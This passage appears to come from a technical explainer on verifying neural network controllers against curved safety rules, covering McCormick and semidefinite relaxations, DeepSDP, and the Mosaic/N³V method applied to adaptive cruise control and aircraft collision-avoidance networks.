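Neither side of this boundary is convex. Under the rule, a pendulum whose height does not change may not speed up. Going from 3 to 3 radians per second is allowed, and so is going from −3 to 3, but the midpoint of these two cases is going from rest to 3, which is not allowed.

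### Bounding one product

A square is a product of a variable with itself, and the standard way to bound a product is due to Garth McCormick, who published it in 1976. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 6. The solver replaces xy with a new variable v. Since x − 1 and y − 2 are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out (x − 1)(y − 2) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ 2x + y − 2. The other three combinations of end points work in the same way:

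v ≥ 2x + y − 2  and  v ≥ 6x + 3y − 18

v ≤ 6x + y − 6  and  v ≤ 2x + 3y − 6

All four constraints are linear. At x = 2 and y = 4, they allow any v from 6 to 10, while the true product is 8. The error is largest at this point, where it equals a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, here 2 × 4 / 4 = 2.

For a square, the two upper bounds merge into the straight line that joins the ends of the curve. If ω′ lies between 2 and 4, that line is 6ω′ − 8, which gives 10 at ω′ = 3 instead of 9. The lower bound can be exact because v ≥ ω² describes a convex region. In the energy rule, the solver makes ω′² as large as possible and ω² as small as possible, so the relaxation loses accuracy only on the predicted velocity. If that velocity is known to within r, the energy error is at most 0.125r² joules per kilogram. For r = 0.2 radians per second, that is 0.005 joules per kilogram, enough to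 lift the pendulum by half a millimetre.

Bounding each product separately ignores the relations between products. For example, if x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then at the point where both are zero, the separate bounds let the solver set x² and y² to 0 and xy to 1. Then (x − y)², which equals x² − 2xy + y², comes out as −2, although no square is negative. Qin and colleagues exclude such combinations by adding a semidefinite constraint. They put the new variables for all the products into a matrix X and the original variables into a vector α, and require X − ααᵀ to be positive semidefinite. This means that for any weighted sum of the original variables, the value X implies for its square must be at least the true square. This single condition is equivalent to infinitely many linear ones, and can be handled by semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation.

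### When a relaxation fails

Suppose a network's two outputs always satisfy y = 8 − 2x, with x between 1 and 3 as before, and the rule is xy ≤ 9. The product never exceeds 8, so the network is safe. The McCormick bounds allow v = 10 at x = 2, so the verifier cannot prove the rule.

It has not found a violation either. The solver's best point pairs x = 2 and y = 4 with a product of 10 instead of 8, so it is a spurious counterexample. In a full problem, the hidden units may also take values that the network would never compute. Unless the input at that point breaks the rule on the real network, the query stays open, because the network may be safe or may break the rule at some other input.

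Splitting the range of x tightens the bounds. If the range is cut at 2, y lies between 4 and 6 on one half and between 2 and 4 on the other. The bounds then give at most 8 on both halves, which proves the rule. Qin and colleagues did not make such cuts, and they describe their method as incomplete. Later verifiers make them automatically by branch and bound.

### What the pendulum experiment found

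Qin and colleagues generated 90,000 pairs of states and next states in the Mujoco physics simulator and set 27,000 aside for testing. They trained two small networks, each with 120 parameters. They trained model B only to predict the next state, and added a penalty to model A's training for errors in the energy and for any increase in it.

Qin and colleagues then used the relaxation to check the energy rule in a small box around each test state. For comparison, they evaluated the network on a fine grid of 239,000 points. With a radius of 0.02 in the network's scaled inputs, or 0.2 radians per second, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of test states, and the relaxation proved the rule for 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap was 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation ran about ten times faster than the grid search. A grid can miss a violation between its points, so the true share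 of states that satisfy the rule may be lower than the search suggests, although Qin and colleagues call the search exhaustive.

About a quarter of the test states therefore failed because the network actually predicted an increase in energy nearby. Some failures are to be expected, since a pendulum hanging at rest loses no energy and even the slightest upward error in its predicted energy breaks the rule.

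In a second comparison, at a radius of 0.06, the method proved the rule for 64.16% of test states with model A and 34.53% with model B. The figure for model A does not fit the earlier results. Enlarging the box cannot remove violations, so the grid search could have passed at most 73.98% of states at this radius. If the relaxation trailed it by 22 points, it would have proved the rule for at most 52%. The paper does not say what differed between the two tests.

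Model B was slightly more accurate on the usual single-step test, with an average test error of 0.054 against 0.072 for model A. But when the researchers fed each network's predictions back into it for 200 steps, model A's pendulum stayed close to the simulator's and came to rest, while model B's kept swinging. The model that did better on the energy check was therefore also better over the longer run, despite its higher single-step error. However, this comparison covers only one pair of networks, and model A had been trained on the property being checked.

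Qin and colleagues also tried leaving out the semidefinite constraint. On model B, including it let them prove the rule for 0.9% more test states at small radii and 4.8% more at larger ones. In theory, the constraint should make no difference here, because the energy rule contains squares but no products of different variables. If a set of values satisfies the separate bounds, setting each remaining entry of X to the product of its two variables satisfies the semidefinite constraint without changing the energy. The reported gain presumably comes from how they implemented the two versions.

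### Rules with exponentials

The same framework covers rules about a classifier's probabilities, which are fractions of exponentials. One such rule limits how far a wrong label may be from the right one in meaning, so that mistaking a ship for a truck counts for less than mistaking it for a frog. If dⱼ is the distance from the true label to label j, the average distance, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, must not exceed 0.23. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, turns this into

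Σ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − 0.23) ≤ 0.

A chord bounds each exponential from above and tangents bound it from below, so an ordinary linear program is enough. On a network with 860,000 parameters, this took 3 to 10 seconds per image. When each pixel could change by up to 6/255 of the brightness range, fewer than 0.9% of the test images had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Rules with products of probabilities were much harder to verify. One such rule limits the expected error when a system reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. With pixel changes of 2/255, the share of undecided cases rose from 4.2% for two digits to 14.1% for three and 26.1% for four. Each extra digit adds another probability to the product, and the errors in the bounds build up.

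### Quadratic constraints for the whole network

For the pendulum, the semidefinite matrix covers only the network's three inputs and three outputs, plus a constant. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) extended the idea to every unit. Its method, DeepSDP, describes the input set, the activations and the safe set by quadratic inequalities, then looks for a weighted sum of them that proves the rule.

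A single ReLU is enough to show how this works. Let y = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, and let the rule be y² ≤ 1. The input range gives 1 − x² ≥ 0. Because y is always either 0 or x, the ReLU gives xy − y² = 0. With weights of 1 and 2,

(1 − x²) + 2(xy − y²) + (y² − 1) = −(x − y)² ≤ 0.

The first term is never negative and the second is zero, so the third cannot be positive, which is the rule. In a larger network, a semidefinite program searches for the weights. Fazlyab and colleagues add inequalities that link pairs of units, which is possible because all the units apply the same function. These inequalities tightened the bounds mostly in deeper networks.

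The safe set can be any region described by finitely many quadratic inequalities on the inputs, the outputs or both, all of which must hold. Each inequality can use any symmetric matrix, so the inside of a disc, the outside of a disc and the pendulum's energy rule can each be written as one inequality. A safe set made of alternatives, such as "left of the obstacle or right of it", does not fit unless the user finds a quadratic region inside it. A rule with a cosine or a square root does not fit either.

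The docking speed limit contains two square roots. Squaring it and dropping the one term that still contains a root gives a sound quadratic rule, v² ≤ 0.04 + 0.0000042·d², where v is the speed and d is the distance to the chief. But at 100 metres the rule excludes speeds above 0.29 m/s, although the true limit is 0.405 m/s, which makes it a worse approximation than even an eight-sided polygon.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared bounds on a single linear output, so their figures measure the relaxation of the network rather than its performance on curved rules. The table gives averages over 100 random networks for each depth, and smaller bounds are better.

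| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite method | Linear relaxation | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8 s |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

The semidefinite bounds are far tighter than the linear ones, which took almost no time to compute. It is unknown how close the semidefinite bounds are to the true values for networks with more than two layers.

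The main weakness is computing time. The matrix has a row and a column for every unit, and linking every pair of units in a network of 500 adds 124,750 weights to the search. Each iteration of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, so doubling the number of units makes an iteration about eight times as long. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most of the links did not tighten the bounds, but they could not tell in advance which ones would.

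### Where these relaxations stand now

Research on semidefinite verification continues, mostly on reducing the computation it requires. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put its practical limit at about 10,000 units, even with the best solvers and specialised hardware. They use semidefinite programming only to derive a formula for a linear bound, which they then use in ordinary bound propagation with one extra parameter per layer.

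The SDP-CROWN formula is for inputs in a ball, which is a curved set. Standard bound propagation first encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a small colour image with 3,072 values. On an image classifier with 65,000 units, SDP-CROWN proved that 63.5% of the test images kept their correct label, taking 73 seconds per image. Three established versions of bound propagation proved this for between 2.5% and 6% of the images. The condition on the outputs in these tests was still linear.

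Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, worked on tightness instead. They also require every entry of the matrix to be non-negative, which is valid once each unit's input is split into positive and negative parts. On random networks with ten hidden units, their bound matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. But a standard solver run directly on this relaxation ran out of memory on a network with eleven layers of eleven units. Their solver scales better, but it can stop at a suboptimal solution, and checking for this still requires solving a semidefinite program of the original size. They too define the output region by a single linear constraint, "following common convention".

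*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) builds on the approach of Fazlyab and colleagues by fitting quadratic descriptions to the range each unit can take. It reports the tightest bounds among the methods compared on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

Most verifiers, however, use linear relaxation, which Akinwande and colleagues call the basis of the state of the art. McCormick's bounds fit into such verifiers easily because they are already linear. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) added an adjustable version of these bounds to α,β-CROWN. It took the bounds from earlier work on verifying transformers, whose attention layers multiply variables. Bound propagation carries forward one upper and one lower plane for each product, and the choice of plane affects the final result.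 In the example with y = 8 − 2x, either upper plane alone gives a maximum of 14. Their average, 4x + 2y − 6, is also a valid bound and gives 10, as good as using both planes. The verifier adjusts how it mixes the planes for each product to get the best bound on the final output.

This tuning cannot remove the error from bounding each product separately. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) compared McCormick's bounds on sums of products with the best possible convex bounds, and proved that McCormick's can be wider by a factor that grows without limit as the number of variables increases.

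## Approximating a braking curve in cruise control, then checking exactly

The bounds that Qin and colleagues put around a pendulum's energy can leave a query undecided. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) combines such bounds with an exact check. Its algorithm, Mosaic, uses a flat-sided approximation of the curve to narrow the search, then tests every suspected violation against the original formula. Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial rules. The paper's running example is adaptive cruise control, where a car must stay far enough behind the car ahead to brake in time.

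### From a proof about braking to a rule for the network

The front car drives at a constant speed, and a network controls the car behind it. The network reads the gap d between the cars and their closing speed v, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. It outputs the rate a, between -100 and 100, at which the rear car should reduce the closing speed. A positive a means braking and a negative a means speeding up. Teuber and colleagues use a relative velocity that is negative when the cars approach, but their formulas are inconsistent about the sign of the acceleration, so this section uses the closing speed instead. They give the numbers without units. In metres and seconds, a braking rate of 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the example is a scaled benchmark rather than a model of a real car.

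A car that brakes at the maximum rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to bring the closing speed down to zero. The gap must therefore satisfy

d ≥ v²/(2B).

With B = 100 and a closing speed of 60, even full braking cannot prevent a collision if the gap is less than 18. The difference d − v²/(2B) is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. Full braking leaves this margin unchanged, and anything gentler reduces it while the cars are still closing.

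The safety proof starts with an abstract controller, or control envelope, which defines the permitted actions without choosing among them. The controller makes a decision at least every T = 0.1 seconds. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other rate a if

d − Tv + ½T²a > (v − Ta)²/(2B).

The left side is the gap at the end of the cycle, and the right side is the braking distance the car will need at that moment. Another condition covers cycles in which the gap shrinks and then grows, because the gap is then smallest partway through the cycle.

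Suppose the closing speed is 60 and the gap is 20. The braking distance is 18, which leaves a margin of 2. If the car keeps its speed for one cycle, the gap falls to 14, which is less than the braking distance, so the envelope forbids this. With full braking, the closing speed falls to 50 and the gap to 14.5, which is more than the 12.5 then required. The gentlest permitted braking rate is about 65.

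Teuber and colleagues prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix a computer's decisions with motion governed by differential equations. Using KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic, they show by induction that d ≥ v²/(2B) is an invariant. The car starts in a state that satisfies the inequality, and every permitted action leads to another such state. The cars therefore never collide, however long the trip lasts.

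To carry this result over to a network, Teuber and colleagues use their method, VerSAILLE. An existing technique, ModelPlex, first converts the envelope into a formula, called a monitor, that is true only for state-action pairs the envelope permits. VerSAILLE then checks whether the network's action makes the monitor false for any state in the invariant. If a sound verifier returns "unsat", the car is as safe under the network as under the abstract controller. Teuber and colleagues prove this by constructing a program inside the logic that behaves exactly like the network and showing that the envelope permits each of its steps.

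An open-loop check of one decision is therefore enough to give a closed-loop guarantee with no time limit. The proof about the envelope does not depend on the network's weights, so engineers can reuse it whenever they retrain the network.

The guarantee holds only within the model, which assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed and that the network makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also limit the query to the range on which they trained the network, with gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. Formally, they discard any run that leaves this range, so the proof does not cover what the network does once the front car is more than 100 ahead.

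### Approximating the parabola

The safe states lie on or above a parabola in the plane of closing speed and gap and form a convex set, but the unsafe states below the parabola do not. For example, the required gaps at closing speeds of 20 and 60 are 2 and 18, so gaps of 1.9 and 17.9 are both unsafe. The midpoint of these two states has a closing speed of 40 and a gap of 9.9, which is safe because the required gap at that speed is 8.

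The query contains this curve twice. A violation occurs when the current state lies inside the parabola, which is a convex condition, and the next state lies outside it, which is a non-convex condition. The second condition also links the network's inputs to its output, because (v − Ta)² contains the product of v and a.

Teuber and colleagues illustrate the approximation with two steps for closing speeds from 0 to 100. For speeds up to 50, they require a gap of 12.5, the minimum safe gap at 50. For higher speeds, they require a gap of 50, the minimum safe gap at 100. Any state that passes this test is safe, so the steps under-approximate the safe set. But just above a speed of 50, the test requires a gap of 50 when about 12.5 would be enough, an error of about 37.5.

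Sloping lines are much more accurate. A chord joining two points on the parabola lies above the curve between them, so it also gives a safe test. Over a strip of speeds of width w, its largest error is w²/(8B), or about 3.1 for a strip 50 wide.

| Closing speed | Gap needed | Gap required by two steps | Gap required by two chords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
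| 60 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| 75 | 28.1 | 50 | 31.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

As with the polygons around a circle, halving the width of each strip cuts the error to a quarter. Twelve equal strips would bring it below 0.1. To approximate the curve from below instead, the user can replace the chord in each strip with the tangent at the strip's middle, which has the same largest error.

Mosaic gets its bounds from OVERT, the algorithm that Mandal and colleagues tried on the docking problem in polar coordinates. The bounds are piecewise linear, and a setting called N controls how fine the pieces are. Each bound is the maximum or minimum of several linear functions, which an ordinary linear query cannot contain.

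Mosaic removes these maxima and minima in two ways. If the pieces meet at a particular value of one variable, it splits the query into cases at that value. If the boundary between them depends on several variables, it replaces the maximum of two linear functions with a single linear function that is never below either of them. It takes a weighted average of the two functions and shifts it upwards until it touches each one where that function exceeds the other by the most. For the larger of z and 0, with z between −2 and 2, this gives z/2 + 1, the same line that bound propagation uses as an upper bound for a ReLU. The replacement avoids a split but loses some accuracy.

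### Linearise, enumerate and filter

In the first of its three stages, Mosaic keeps each exact curved inequality in the query and adds its linear bounds as two implications. The inner approximation implies the inequality, and the inequality implies the outer approximation. Both implications are true throughout the permitted range, so adding them doesn't change the query's solutions.

Mosaic then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, each with a linear query in normal form. With the coarsest bounds, the cruise-control rule produces 20 such queries, each with up to ten alternatives. Mosaic passes only the linear inequalities to an ordinary verifier, leaving out the curved ones. If the verifier finds no solution to any of these relaxed queries, the network is safe and Mosaic stops.

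In the second stage, the verifier lists the places where violations may occur. Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, but Mosaic has to find them all because the first may be spurious while a real one lies elsewhere. Teuber and colleagues use nnenum, whose final star sets each correspond to one pattern of active and inactive units. For each pattern that may contain a violation, nnenum returns the polytope of inputs that produce that pattern and the network's formula on that polytope. A tool that returns only single counterexamples also works if Mosaic computes the polytope around each one, excludes that polytope and calls the tool again.

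The third stage works because a ReLU network is affine within a polytope around any counterexample, meaning its output there is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Mosaic can substitute this formula for the whole network and use an SMT solver to check whether the exact rule fails anywhere in the polytope. The only unknowns left are the network's inputs, and cruise control has two.

Suppose that for closing speeds from 59 to 60 and gaps from 20 to 21, the network's output is a = v + 30. After one cycle, the closing speed is 0.9v − 3, which is between 50.1 and 51. The two-step approximation requires a gap of 50 at such speeds, so the linear verifier reports a violation for every state in the rectangle. The solver then receives the exact question: are there values of v and d in these ranges for which

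d − 0.095v + 0.15 ≤ (0.9v − 3)²/200 ?

The left side is never below 14.45 and the right side is never above 13.01, so the condition cannot hold, and Mosaic discards the region as spurious. This check would be the same length for a network with ten thousand units.

The method is complete because a network with finitely many ReLUs has finitely many such regions, and a solver can decide any polynomial question about each of them. In the worst case, the number of regions can still double with every added unit. But the doubly exponential running time of exact polynomial reasoning now depends only on the number of inputs. For a 256-unit network with two inputs, the solver handles two variables per region, whereas encoding the whole network would require at least 258.

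### Running times and retraining

Teuber and colleagues trained two controllers by reinforcement learning, a small one with two layers of 64 ReLU units and a large one with four layers of 64. They ran their tool, N³V, on both controllers and on a retrained version of the large one, with different settings for the bounds. The last column of the table gives the number of regions for the large controller that the exact check rejected as spurious.

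| Linear bounds | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained | Spurious regions, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| Coarsest (N = 1) | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| Finer (N = 2) | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| Finest (N = 3) | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

The bounds affect only the running time, because the exact check ensures the right answer even without them. With no bounds, the solver has to examine thousands more regions. The coarsest bounds reduced the running time on all three networks, from 228 seconds to 87 on the large one.

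Finer bounds did not reliably help. On the large network, N = 2 took 300 seconds, longer than using no bounds, and left almost as many spurious regions. Teuber and colleagues suggest this is because finer bounds create more linear queries, and because the single lines that replace maxima may make a nominally finer bound looser in places. N = 2 left three times as many spurious regions as N = 1, which suggests looser bounds. N = 3 left the fewest but still took longer than N = 1, which suggests the extra queries added time. Teuber and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

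The large network was unsafe. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues started simulations in the regions that N³V had listed and found a run that ended in a crash. The unsafe action came at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. The car needed a gap of only 3.1 at that speed, so it could still have avoided the collision.

Teuber and colleagues used the same list to retrain the network. In two further rounds of training, about 13% of the runs started inside the unsafe regions. N³V then proved the new network safe except in a small region with gaps below 0.08, closing speeds of up to 2, and opening speeds of up to 0.1. They propose handling this region with a backup controller that brakes fully. The guarantee for an unlimited trip depends on that backup, because the proof for the other states does not rule out the car entering this region.

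### An airship with a costlier exact check

The filtering stage was slower in another of their examples, an airship that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. Teuber and colleagues adapted an existing safety proof and trained a controller for 1.4 million steps. The controller then flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The turbulence in training was random, so the sequences of gusts that would expose the mistakes almost never occurred.

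This analysis took 4.1 hours, with a limit of 4 seconds for each exact check. The limit makes the method incomplete in practice, because if the solver runs out of time on a region, the violation there is neither confirmed nor ruled out. N³V confirmed real violations in 72 regions and listed the others as potentially unsafe. The main bottlenecks were constructing the bounds and using the solver to search for real counterexamples.

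### Why approximation from one side failed

Teuber and colleagues also tried to prove the cruise-control result with NNV, which verifies closed-loop systems with star sets. They wanted to show that no run starts inside the invariant and ends outside it. NNV does not accept curved regions, so they had to approximate the parabola. Without an exact check afterwards, neither over-approximating nor under-approximating it worked.

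Enlarging the set of starting states adds states in which the car is already lost. For example, the tangent to the parabola at a closing speed of 50 requires a gap of only 17.5 at a speed of 60. A car with a gap of 17.6 passes this test but will crash even under full braking. NNV would then find an unsafe run for any controller, even a perfect one. Adding more tangents makes the band of lost states thinner but never removes it. Because full braking only preserves the margin, a car that starts slightly outside the parabola cannot get back inside while the cars are closing.

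Teuber and colleagues divided the gaps into narrow strips and left out closing speeds within a distance ε of the limit, although those states matter most. They approximated the region outside the parabola with line segments and added a check to NNV for the several alternatives this created. With strips 0.25 wide, segments 1 wide and ε = 5, NNV "verified" the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3, but it also "verified" the original network, which they already knew to be unsafe.

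At a gap of 2, the car can still stop from any closing speed up to 20, but this test only covered speeds up to 15, leaving out the fastest quarter of the range, where the controller has the least room for error. The result also depended heavily on the three settings, which Teuber and colleagues had no principled way to choose.

Flat-sided regions could still work if the region itself were an invariant, as in the certificate proofs for the docking spacecraft. For cruise control, the chords in the table don't bound an invariant region. A car that starts where two chords meet is on the parabola, and full braking takes it along the parabola, which is below the next chord and so outside the region. Each edge of a flat-sided invariant has to be at least as steep as the parabola at the fastest speed on that edge. With two speed strips of width 50, the required gap rises to 25 at a speed of 50 and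 to 75 at a speed of 100, where the true requirement is 50. With n strips, the excess at a speed of 100 is 50/n, so ten strips would require a gap of 55. The chords' error shrinks much faster and is at most 0.125 with ten strips. Teuber and colleagues' comparison does not include a flat-sided invariant region.

### Comparison with closed-loop tools and general solvers

In a simpler test, Teuber and colleagues ran four closed-loop tools on just 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, or one decision cycle. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no conclusion in any of the configurations tried (four, ten and twelve, respectively). N³V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for an unlimited time.

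Mosaic's developers produced these figures and chose the other tools' settings. The closed-loop tools were designed for a different problem, determining what can happen within a fixed time. They also had to track the car's motion themselves, while N³V started from a finished proof about braking. Its 124 seconds do not include the human work behind that proof. The other tools came from the 2022 round of the ARCH-COMP competition. There have been later rounds, including the one in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), so the results may not reflect how current versions perform.

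The comparison with general solvers tests the exact check more directly, because these solvers used the same rule. Teuber and colleagues wrote the entire large network as a formula and gave six solvers 12 hours for each query.

| Solver | Original network (unsafe) | Retrained network (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
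| cvc5 | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
| MathSAT | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| N³V | violation found in 87 s | proof in 124 s |

N³V also uses Z3, which failed when it received the whole network. N³V instead sends Z3 many small queries in two variables and uses nnenum to handle the ReLUs.

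Teuber and colleagues also rebuilt a technique that Genin and colleagues had developed for a simplified aircraft controller. It approximates the curved rule with boxes and passes the resulting linear problem to Z3. On the large cruise-control network, it had not finished after 50 hours. This is weaker evidence against the technique because the original networks and exact formulas were not public and Teuber and colleagues had to adapt it to a different problem.

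The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified with N³V had 270 ReLU units, which is small by the standards of image classifiers. It was part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tools that check whether an image keeps its label when it changes slightly can handle far larger networks, but each query covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, while N³V covers the controller's full range of inputs. N³V also benefits from the small number of inputs, since each exact check has one unknown per network input.

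The 2026 verification contest included a cruise-control benchmark with nonlinear rules, so other developers now try their tools on problems of this kind. Two studies from 2025 extend the work of Teuber and colleagues, but both share authors with the original paper, so neither is an independent test.

### Errors in the network's output

The cruise-control proof ignores rounding. On the parabola, however, the only safe action is to brake at exactly the maximum rate, so the car leaves the safe set if rounding or a worn brake reduces that rate even slightly. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) showed in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that the original control envelope is therefore not robust to output errors.

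They describe robustness as a game. In each cycle, the controller picks an action that the envelope permits, and an opponent then changes the action by up to a fixed amount. The envelope is robust if the controller can keep the system safe whatever the opponent does. A robot that can only move towards a wall always loses, even if it stops early, because the opponent can add a little movement in every cycle until the robot hits the wall. Allowing the robot to reverse solves the problem.

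Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the cruise-control envelope so it no longer relies on perfect full braking, and proved the new version safe and robust. They then verified the controller again, allowing an error of up to 1 in an output that ranges from −100 to 100. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.02 minutes for the original rule with exact arithmetic. They attribute the difference to the new rule's more complicated logical structure, which probably produces more linear queries.

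Such an allowance need not shrink the set of permitted states by much. For example, assuming a braking rate of 99 instead of 100 would raise the gap needed at a closing speed of 60 from 18 to about 18.2.

After the error bound was proved, a separate tool called Daisy generated a version of the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a set number of digits after the point. Daisy guarantees that this version's output stays within 1 of the ideal output, so the safety proof covers the generated program. Generating the program took 1.53 hours, and it uses 31-bit and 32-bit numbers. The guarantee excludes sensor errors because the researchers modelled only output errors for this controller.

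### A front car that changes speed

The original example also assumes that the front car never changes speed. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, removed this assumption in a case study of highway driving. The front car may now brake or accelerate at any time, and the rear car's reaction time and braking power may vary within limits. If the rear car is guaranteed a braking rate of at least b and the front car can brake at up to B, the gap between them, after subtracting a car's length, must exceed

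v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

where v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's. Further terms account for the time until the next decision.

Because of the minus sign, even the safe set is no longer convex. Suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s² and the rear car drives at 30 m/s. It needs a gap of more than 80 metres behind a car driving at 10 m/s, but any gap above zero is enough behind one driving at 30 m/s. Gaps of 81 metres and 1 metre are safe in these cases. Their midpoint, a gap of 41 metres behind a car driving at 20 m/s, is unsafe because the rear car needs more than 50 metres. Tangents alone can no longer enclose the safe set tightly, but Mosaic can use the same procedure because the rule is still polynomial.

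Prebet and colleagues used N³V to analyse two networks that choose among braking, coasting and accelerating. The analyses took 3.6 hours and 1.9 hours. Both networks were unsafe, and N³V exhaustively described their unsafe behaviour.

Prebet and colleagues also found a mismatch between the written specification and the simulator that came with the case study. According to the specification, the brake action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, the action lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If a car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, the brake action would make it accelerate to 15. No proof based on the specification could apply to networks trained with this configuration, so they trained new ones that controlled the acceleration directly.

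## Splitting a collision-avoidance rule with trillions of cases

The cruise-control rule expands into about 2,400 combinations of linear constraints, few enough for a computer to list. Teuber and colleagues also applied Mosaic to a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, whose rule can expand into up to 39 trillion combinations. The boundaries are curved here too, but most of the difficulty comes from the number of alternatives in the rule.

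### The networks and their advisories

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. It uses a table of scores for every piece of advice, or advisory, in every situation, and issues the advisory with the highest score. These tables can be too large for certified avionics hardware, so researchers have trained networks to imitate them. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table with nine networks totaling 103 kilobytes. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time, but simulations cannot prove that the remaining differences are harmless.

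Teuber and colleagues analysed somewhat larger networks from VerticalCAS, an open-source system that gives only vertical advice and is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X for commercial aircraft. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes nine such networks, one for each advisory that the pilot may already be following. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units, 270 in total. Its inputs are the altitude h of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to the pilot's own, the climb rates of both aircraft, and the time τ until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It outputs a score for each of the nine advisories.

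| Advisory | Vertical rate required | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | any | none |
| Do not climb | zero or downward | g/4 |
| Do not descend | zero or upward | g/4 |
| Descend, or climb | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/4 |
| Strengthen descent, or climb, to 1,500 | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 |
| Strengthen descent, or climb, to 2,500 | at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

The last column gives the minimum acceleration the pilot must apply until the aircraft reaches the required rate, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity, g. Some advisories can follow only certain others. Five can follow "do not climb", seven can follow "climb", and all nine can follow a strengthened advisory.

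The safety rule prohibits near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

### A curved boundary for each advisory

As with cruise control, the query comes from an existing safety proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions and speeds for which each advisory is safe and checked the result with a theorem prover. Teuber and colleagues took their control envelope and invariant from this work, which they also credit with showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

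The curves come from the aircraft's flight path. Suppose a pilot has a climb rate of v, and the advisory requires a higher rate u and an acceleration a. After τ seconds, the aircraft has gained at least

vτ + ½aτ²  if it is still accelerating, that is, if τ < (u − v)/a

uτ − (u − v)²/(2a)  otherwise.

An aircraft in level flight that has to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 feet per second, takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet while doing so. After 10 seconds it has gained at least 211 feet. If a level-flying intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally at that moment, it has to be at least 100 feet below the aircraft. The intruder can therefore be up to 111 feet above the aircraft's present altitude, and "climb" is still safe advice.

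The network's inputs do not include how fast the aircraft are closing horizontally, so they do not determine how long the intruder will stay within 500 feet. Julian and colleagues therefore assume that the intruder may never leave. An aircraft descending when the advisory arrives may still be losing height at time τ, so the lowest point of its path also matters under this assumption.

The terms τ², v² and vτ curve the boundary, but they involve only the network's inputs. The rule uses the outputs in linear comparisons of scores. In cruise control, by contrast, the network's output was part of the curved inequality.

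The rule has many cases because the flight path depends on which advisory has the highest score, whether it requires the pilot to go up or down, and whether the aircraft reaches the required rate before the intruder arrives. The intruder can also be above or below the aircraft. The resulting query has up to 112 distinct conditions, with "and" and "or" nested up to nine levels deep. Comparing the nine scores in pairs would add more cases, since they have 362,880 possible orders. Teuber and colleagues avoid this by treating "this advisory has the highest score" as one condition.

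### Why expansion produces trillions of combinations

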